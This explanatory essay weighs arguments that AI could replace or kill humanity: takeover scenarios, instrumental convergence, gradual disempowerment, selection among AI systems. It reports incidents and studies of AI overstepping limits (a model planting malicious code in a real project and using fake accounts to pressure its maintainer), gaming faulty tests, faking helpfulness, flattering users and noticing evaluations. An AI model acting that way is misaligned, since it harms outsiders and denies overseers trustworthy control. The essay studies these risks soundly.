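Machine successors might exist without our having seen them if they expand at nearly the speed of light, because they would become visible only shortly before they arrived. Aaronson's *Once we can see them, it's too late* explains a later model of Hanson's with this feature. Such speed would not explain why they haven't already arrived. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, which disagrees with Alexander, points out that our local group of galaxies has over a trillion stars and is nearly 10 billion years old. If expanding machines were common there, they would probably have reached Earth long before humans existed.

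The machines might also be hard to see. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, reports on a paper by Sergey Ivliev that connects the silence with AI in space. Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a similar proposal, in which advanced AI spreads efficiently and inconspicuously instead of building giant structures that glow with waste heat. This is possible, and astronomers have searched only a small fraction of stars for such heat. But it would explain the silence only if every expanding civilisation behaved this way.

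*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that the lack of visible alien civilisations is evidence that runaway AI won't happen here. Human energy use has grown about ten-million-fold so far, and the post estimates that it would have to grow by a further factor of between a thousand and ten trillion to be visible from far away. Since nobody sees such growth elsewhere, something presumably stops it. Commenters objected that we see no civilisations that kept control of their AI either. If there are hardly any civilisations of either kind, their absence is very weak evidence about what happens to a civilisation that builds AI.

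Nobody knows whether other civilisations exist. Claude (2026), *Where is everybody?*, an analysis by Anthropic's AI model, puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, with nobody on the way from another galaxy, at 73 per cent. Under the assumptions behind other well-known views, the chance ranges from 13 to 94 per cent. According to *SIA doomsday*, the self-indication assumption favours worlds with many civilisations at our stage, and in a silent universe those are the worlds where the filter comes later. So the assumption that defuses the doomsday argument also gives a different reason for much the same worry.

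### Is intelligence bad for survival?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) suggests that the Great Filter might be general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years and cyanobacteria around three billion, without anything like general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has lasted 300,000 years and has already invented several ways to destroy itself. Klotz argues that this danger comes from intelligence itself, because the ability to understand and change the world is also the ability to wreck it, and that even a well-aligned AI would have the same weakness.

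The comparison of lifespans is poor evidence. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are lineages of many species that came and went, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. A fairer comparison would be with other single mammal species, which typically last roughly a million years. *Homo sapiens* is young by that standard, and its youth doesn't show how long it will last. Klotz also acknowledges survivorship bias. The ancient lineages are the ones that happened to survive, and nearly all the species that died out also lacked general intelligence.

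Klotz also cites mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of species died out, and the survivors tended to be small animals with broad diets that could shelter in burrows or water. Palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the survivors' traits. But no animal alive then could have understood an asteroid, let alone deflected one, so the extinction is evidence about slightly larger brains, not general intelligence. Klotz calls this a fair point but replies that intelligence's power to prevent a mass extinction is unproven.

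The best biological evidence in the paper is a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction. Large brains go with long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters, so populations recover slowly from losses. This disadvantage comes from how mammals reproduce, and an AI that can copy itself in minutes wouldn't share it. Klotz also cites contrary evidence from an earlier study, which found lower death rates among birds with relatively large brains.

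Without the biology, the argument rests on the observation that people took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. This shows that a clever species can become dangerous to itself very quickly, but the evidence comes from a single species that has so far survived its own inventions. Klotz accepts that the evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, and calls the value of general intelligence an open question. If he is right about the danger, machines that took over from people would also risk inventing something that destroyed them, and they would probably invent things much faster.

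## Could superintelligent machines kill everyone?

The best-known argument that superintelligence would destroy humanity comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill every person on Earth. The machine would only need goals that conflict with human survival and the ability to achieve them; it wouldn't have to hate anyone.

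In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues break the argument into four claims: superintelligence is reachable with current techniques, its goals would be incompatible with human survival, it could overpower human oversight, and the first such failure would be irreversible. They call this a simplified interpretation. The conclusion follows only if all four claims are true.

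### From training to takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to keep improving as companies add computing power and data, with no barrier between today's systems and superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues cite rising test scores across generations of models as evidence, though sceptics doubt the trend will reach superintelligence. The argument covers only current techniques, so it wouldn't apply if engineers found another way to build a superintelligence that let them choose its goals.

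Developers currently can't write goals directly into an AI system. Instead, they run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour earns high scores. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that training rewards a system for what it does, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The difference may show only when circumstances change. In one experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, because going right had earned just as much reward in training as going for the coin. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers dispute how far results from such simple systems apply to large language models,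 the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped them do so when food was scarce. People now make sweeteners that satisfy the taste without providing the energy. A superintelligence would have far more options than it had in training, so its behaviour might depart from its makers' intentions in a similar way. The comparison may overstate the problem, because engineers, unlike natural selection, can examine the system they are training and retrain it.

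Yudkowsky and Soares think the details of a superintelligent machine's goals hardly matter, because the same intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed this idea, which is called instrumental convergence. A machine for proving theorems and a machine for selling shoes would both do better with more computers and money, and neither would achieve much after someone switched it off. So machines with very different goals could all have reason to seek resources and resist interference.

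Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this argument is conditional and doesn't show that every capable AI must seek power. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal if people stay in charge, is certain to reach it if it takes over, and has no chance if it tries to take over and fails. Trying makes sense only if the attempt is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. But if people would oppose the goal, leaving the system only a 5 per cent chance under human control, even an attempt with a 6 per cent chance of success is worth making. A system therefore has the strongest reason to seek power when it has ambitious goals that people would oppose and no built-in limits on how it pursues them.

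Such a system could do great harm through indifference. Stephen Hawking compared people to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric scheme. Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it. Rendall and colleagues reply that it is contested whether intelligent beings converge on the same moral views, and that a machine might recognise the right values without acting on them.

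Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose a conflict with superintelligent machines. They compare it to a game against the best chess program, which will predictably win even though nobody can predict its moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with the armies, power stations and factories. A chess program can beat a strong player despite starting with fewer pieces, but not with only a king. The size of people's advantage would depend partly on how much they had already handed over to machines. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent.

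Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody could learn from one that killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a misaligned system would hide its goals until people had lost control, so there would be no usable warning. That claim already looks too strong, because several warning signs in weaker systems became public in 2026. Developers may still learn the wrong lessons from them, or more capable systems may show fewer signs.

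### Evidence from today's systems

One warning came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 it set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. To measure the models' full abilities, it left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A person spotted and rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

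AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of the agents' persistence at a hard task. Nobody had told them either to deceive people or not to. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people or organisations. It calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

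Mythos 5's written reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when allowed to continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

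This supports the claim that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers want. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harming a stranger, but it didn't act on that answer during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the bad reasons always favoured carrying on, and they think the motive was probably to finish the task. They had no details of how Anthropic trained the model, so both explanations are tentative. Even if they are right, finishing a task is a much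 less ambitious goal than gaining lasting power. An explicit prohibition also prevented most of the attacks.

They then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which each model could attack an outsider. The last column of the table shows the main reason each model gave in its written reasoning when it stopped short of attacking.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
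|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might have got past the obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet.

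Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that such awareness influenced a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.

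Serious incidents seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. But the search looked for signs of internet access, and its first stage flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, so most of the 481 million are weak evidence of what a model does when it has the chance to cause harm. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about, but it lists among the limits of that judgement that models might be aware of being tested without this being detected.

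Developers also have trouble deciding what to reward. Rendall and colleagues note that the rewards used in training only approximate what people want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Some systems have knowingly broken rules to earn rewards.

This is further evidence that training can produce the wrong goal. A machine that wants a high score won't necessarily want power, but it could if controlling the scoring became the surest way to get that score.

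Rates of misbehaviour also vary widely between models, even within one company. In AISI's simulated scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for the later Mythos 5.1. If better training explains much of that fall, developers can strongly influence this behaviour, which counts against the idea that current methods are bound to fail. But 0.3 per cent would still mean 3,000 attempted attacks in every million runs, and Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a machine for which a single failure could kill everyone.

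### Can anyone predict this from first principles?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the takeover argument relies too much on theory. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. The people who do build them have repeatedly been surprised by how they generalise from millions of training environments. He particularly doubts that models pursue a single narrow goal with perfect consistency, because in practice their behaviour is more varied and draws on the many human characters in their training data. He still accepts that a powerful system with bad goals could threaten humanity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

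In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies that nobody ever denied the complications. He says that if Amodei's experience shows that the predictions will fail in ways that are good for people, Amodei should explain how. He also complains that Amodei makes his opponents sound more extreme than they are by attributing to them the view that AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity.

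Häggström is right that not understanding how training generalises is no reason to expect a good outcome, but it doesn't justify Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of a bad one either. They argue that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the path to it, as when an ice cube melts in hot water. People can predict that the ice will melt because physicists know why the movements of individual molecules don't affect the result, but nobody has a comparable theory of the goals that training produces. Mythos 5 behaved inconsistently and showed no sign of a secret long-term plan, yet it still attacked a stranger. Amodei's objection weakens the case for near-certainty much more than the case for taking the risk seriously.

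### Carlsmith's calculation

One way to deal with uncertainty about the steps is to give each a probability. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in 2021 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
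|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
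| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Yudkowsky objects to multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of six steps gets 53 per cent, and someone who is 80 per cent sure gets 26 per cent, so a little extra caution at every step halves the answer. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent, but Trump won. People who use this method often forget that success at the early stages makes success at the later ones more likely. They may also leave out other routes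 to the same result. For instance, careless developers might cause a catastrophe even if safe systems were no harder to build than dangerous ones.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if they are right and the steps cover every route. A useful check is to break the opposite conclusion into steps too. If survival required five safeguards to work, and each had an 80 per cent chance of working given that the earlier ones did, humanity would have a 33 per cent chance of surviving. Someone who finds both calculations convincing has probably missed something in at least one of them.

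### Why would a takeover kill everyone?

Carlsmith's 5 per cent includes outcomes in which humanity is permanently disempowered but billions of people live on, so it is not a probability of extinction. A machine that had taken over might lose little by letting them live. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving people enough to live on.

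In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because that is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77, he writes, although that is about the same fraction of his fortune. But Arnault has some concern for other people, and a machine trained on human writing might too. Even very slight concern could be enough when the sacrifice is so small. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who takes this possibility seriously, guessed in 2023 that a machine takeover would kill most people in about half of cases.

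An indifferent machine could have practical reasons to kill people, since they might try to switch it off or build a second superintelligence with different goals. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people fear a takeover and the AI system accounts for the risk of being shut down. Each side then has an incentive to strike first, even if both would do better by cooperating. People might also die as a side effect. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes, as a possibility and not a forecast, a scenario in which solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people eventually starve.

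The sunlight comparison is also less reassuring at the start of a takeover, when a superintelligence would have only the Earth's resources and people could still threaten it. Later it might have the whole solar system and nothing to fear from people, and sparing them would mean giving up far less. But killing billions of scattered people would take effort and might provoke resistance. Extinction is therefore most likely if the takeover is violent, or if the machine keeps expanding without any concern for people. The argument for disempowerment depends on neither condition, so it is stronger than the argument for extinction.

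### Could the machines carry on alone?

Machines that killed everyone would be successors only if they could keep civilisation running afterwards. They would need to operate mines and power stations, make new chips, and repair their own equipment. Some factories already run for long periods with hardly anyone inside, but people still maintain the equipment, supply the materials and make most of the spare parts. A superintelligence with long-term goals would have a strong reason to keep people alive until robots could do that work. If it killed everyone deliberately and competently, the result would therefore probably be terminal extinction with machine heirs.

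A less competent system, or people using AI as a weapon, could cause final extinction instead. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, countries automate their armies, and the machines keep fighting as the people who built them die out. Those machines would eventually break down unless they could also run an economy. In another scenario, robotics companies automate mining and manufacturing so thoroughly by 2029 that robots can produce more robots. That would remove the main obstacle to machines surviving without people. The 2029 date is part of the story, not an estimate.

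Until robots could do the work that keeps them running, superintelligent machines would depend on human workers. This would give people some protection against extermination but less against a takeover, because a system could gain control of companies or governments while people kept running power stations for wages. People would then lose control first, and the risk of extinction would grow as robots took over the remaining jobs.

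## Could machines displace people without attacking them?

A hostile superintelligence would have reason to spare people while it needed them to run the power stations. Companies and governments need people too, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why modern institutions serve people as well as they do. Employers pay workers because they want the work done, and states educate children partly because they will need engineers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines could fill all these roles better and more cheaply, people might permanently lose their influence without any machine rebelling.

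People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because very little gets done unless enough of them turn up for work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy without it. People could lose it even without badly aligned AI, because each system could do what its owner asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want.

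### Economies, states and cultures without people

In today's economy, people mostly make things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to paying for labour. Cafés sell the coffee people like because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. If machines did the work, that money would go to whoever owned the machines, and businesses would have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

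Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other tasks. AI might learn those other tasks too. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would then be slower than its rivals. Young people would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers would make automation more attractive. People need not become poorer at first, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which they get richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing.

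States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out official decisions. This gives people some leverage even under a dictator, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might not refuse, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they started. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws too complicated for anyone to check, and they would lose less by ignoring voters.

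Culture also depends on people, because religions, songs and political ideas survive only if people pass them on. An idea that ruins everyone who believes it therefore tends to die out. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies would adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so Sydney is weak evidence of how culture would develop if it no longer depended on people.

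### Work without a living wage

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is the principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, an hour of machine time spent on one job can't be spent on another, so more gets done if people do the jobs where the machines' advantage is smallest. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. Cooking a meal takes the machine as long as writing five reports, but it takes the person only as long as writing one, so the person should cook and the machine should write.

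Comparative advantage doesn't determine how much the person earns. If an hour of machine time costs $1, the machine can cook a meal for 5 cents, so a person who takes an hour to cook the same meal has a job that pays at most 5 cents an hour. If machines were so scarce that an hour of their time cost $400, the person could earn up to $20 an hour. Wages would depend on machines staying scarce, and companies would have a strong incentive to build more of them. In practice people might not even get the 5-cent job, because hiring and supervising them also costs money.

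Cheap machine labour would also make many things cheaper, so 5 cents might buy more than it does now. But food and housing require land and energy, which the machines' owners would also want. Kulveit and colleagues warn that necessities could become unaffordable even as the economy grew. In their simplified scenario, inspired by the work of economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last. Early wage growth would therefore be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

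People who owned shares in the machines could live well without wages. But they might still lose influence, as English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting in a strong position. People without shares would depend on the state's willingness to keep paying them.

### The comparison with oil states

In political science, a "rentier state" is a country whose government relies largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if most of a government's revenue comes from AI companies' profits. Several oil-rich monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in how the country is run, which is close to disempowerment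 with prosperity.

The comparison has exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income if they are in place before the money arrives. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly, because few of them work or serve in an army, yet democracies spend heavily on them. But they vote, and most workers expect to be old one day, so their treatment may not predict what would happen if hardly anyone worked. AI could reduce a government's dependence on people much further than oil does, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, who can turn against it.

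### How one loss speeds another

People might hope to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by voting for a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would leave people dependent on the state just as the state was coming to depend less on them. A government that provides everyone's income could threaten to stop paying it. If people instead asked the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it would gain more control over what they read and hear.

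Companies that profited from replacing workers could also spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising to influence lawmakers and public attitudes, much as tobacco companies did for decades. Looser rules would allow more automation, which would fund more lobbying. The theory is plausible, but it gives little indication of how fast this would happen. People would have many chances to interrupt the process if each step took a generation, but far fewer if each took a year.

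Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include the feedback that worsens displacement but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or their independence tend to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Countries also differ so much in their laws and politics that AI is unlikely to spread the same way everywhere. Jedlička thinks even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

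This makes an unopposed decline unlikely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance would probably be most effective before machines had taken over most of the work. Differences between countries could help if some kept people in charge, though those countries might be at a disadvantage in competition with others.

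### Would people's own AI protect them?

A serious objection is that aligned AI could help people deal with these changes. An assistant that understood law and economics better than any expert could warn its owner about a harmful bill, expose a misleading advertisement or bargain with an employer. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates that advocate for people as a possible remedy.

A warning doesn't help much when avoiding the harm depends on other people's choices. An aligned assistant could tell a factory owner that replacing workers with robots would leave workers everywhere with less power, but if the owner kept the workers and competitors replaced theirs, the factory might close. The owners' assistants could perhaps negotiate a rule that bound all the owners. Much would also depend on whom each system served, because a company with a million AI advocates would probably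 get its way more often than a person with one.

People may not want the warnings either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from 12 to 19 December 2025. The system rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the chatbot's, or take personal decisions away from the user. The paper calls this disempowerment, but uses the word for something that happens to one person in one situation and needn't be permanent.

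Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. In some conversations, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that government agents were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word, and some of those users later said things like "it wasn't me".

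Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so less often than average when they had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of regret. A company that trained its assistants only to please users could therefore end up with assistants that flatter people instead of warning them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the chatbot, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

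The study covers single conversations with one company's product, and bad advice about a relationship doesn't by itself mean that society is losing control. Two of its four authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study's results neither confirm nor refute that paper's larger argument. They do make it less safe to assume that commercial assistants will protect their users' long-term interests.

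### Natural selection among AI systems

The way AI systems are selected for copying might also make them serve people less. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection can act on anything, living or not, if individuals differ, copies resemble the originals, and some kinds leave more copies than others. AI development meets all three conditions, because companies train many different models, build new ones from the methods and outputs of old ones, and run far more copies of the successful ones. The systems wouldn't need to want to reproduce, just as a flu virus doesn't. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems, meaning those that get themselves copied and kept running even at people's expense, and thinks this could end in human extinction.

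Small differences in growth add up. Suppose one lineage of AI systems makes up 1 per cent of the total and grows by 10 per cent a generation, while all the others grow by 5 per cent. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.10/1.05 every generation, so the lineage makes up half the total after about 99 generations and 99 per cent after another 99. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts one AI generation at between three months and a year, so the first 99 would take between 25 and 99 years. The slower systems would still have grown about 125-fold in that time. Falling behind leads to dying out only if the two groups compete for something limited, such as electricity or customers.

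Whether this is bad for people depends on why one lineage grows faster than another. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that animals compete for resources and status because their ancestors had to survive on their own. AI systems have no bodies to maintain, and people keep the ones that are useful to them. Heylighen therefore expects selection to make AI submissive and sees no reason for it to develop a desire to dominate. He does see a danger in flattery, because a chatbot that always agrees can make a paranoid user more paranoid.

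Much of the selection that happens now does work that way, which is also why dogs don't rule people. But an AI system can be useful to its buyer and harmful to everyone else. It can also do harm without wanting to dominate, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it attacked a stranger's software project. Heylighen's argument also depends on people continuing to choose which systems survive, and they might not always do so.

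### When selection keeps AI helpful

Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because they would need them. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to work out when that would be true. In each cycle of training and use, an AI system either uses some of its resources to help people or puts them all into copying itself. Helping leaves fewer resources for copying, so lineages that help less normally grow faster. But the systems in a lineage share software and equipment, so one flaw or power shortage can disable them all. If people then repair the helpful systems first, helping makes a lineage more likely to recover.

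Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of such a failure in each cycle, helping uses up a tenth of a system's resources, and people repair only systems that have helped. A lineage that never helped would grow fastest at first, but the first failure would wipe it out if it couldn't repair itself. One that always helped would use far more resources than it needed to in order to secure repairs. The lineage that does best in the long run helps in a fraction of cases equal to the chance of failure divided by the share of resources that helping uses, which here is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent.

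That fraction shrinks as AI gets better at repairing itself. If AI can do a tenth as much repair as people provide, its best strategy is to help in about 10 per cent of cases. If it can do about a fifth as much, its best strategy is not to help at all. In this example, selection stops favouring helpfulness long before AI can match people's ability to repair it. This can also happen without any technical progress if AI systems become so numerous that people can repair only a few of them.

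People also have to repair the right systems. With the same figures, and even if AI can't repair itself at all, selection favours helpfulness only if people repair more than about 86 per cent of helpful systems and fewer than about 14 per cent of the rest. Telling them apart takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still benefit, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to others.

Punishing unhelpful systems can work, but harsher punishment isn't always better. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge a tenth of systems and restrict the copying of any they judge unhelpful. Genuinely helpful systems do best only if the penalty cuts copying by between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, systems do better by ignoring people. Harsher penalties favour systems that fake helpfulness, because the inspectors never catch them but sometimes punish honest systems by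 mistake.

Selection could also favour some helpfulness but not enough for people to survive. In the model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, other AI activity makes it shrink, and both effects increase as AI multiplies. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only when the failures happened. In 52 per cent of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one run where it didn't, early failures were rarer, so AI multiplied before people could build up their capacity for repair, and the human population fell towards zero. AI that depends entirely on people for repairs can't drive the human population to zero in the model, because its own population collapses as theirs declines.

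Lo and Zhao describe their results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody knows the values of most of the quantities involved. They also assume that AI activity that doesn't help people harms them. The model is therefore better evidence that AI could stop serving people than that people would die out as a result.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents imitate each other, so bad behaviour can spread among them without a new generation of models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected.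 The instructions forbade cheating.

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Teams: only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Teams: a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| Teams: a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Networks of 256: no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Networks of 256: at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. But agents also started cheating on their own in teams whose instructions mentioned that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. A third of those agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

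In the networks, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. With one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds, but it reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with teams, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if they had seen a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label. These results only partly support the hope that honest AI will protect people.

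The agents were imitating each other rather than inheriting a trait. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference almost disappeared, and none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on their second problem. The experiments show that a group of AI agents can behave much worse than its members do alone, but not that such behaviour lasts from one generation of models to the next, or that the agents had any goal beyond a passing score.

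### From lost influence to extinction

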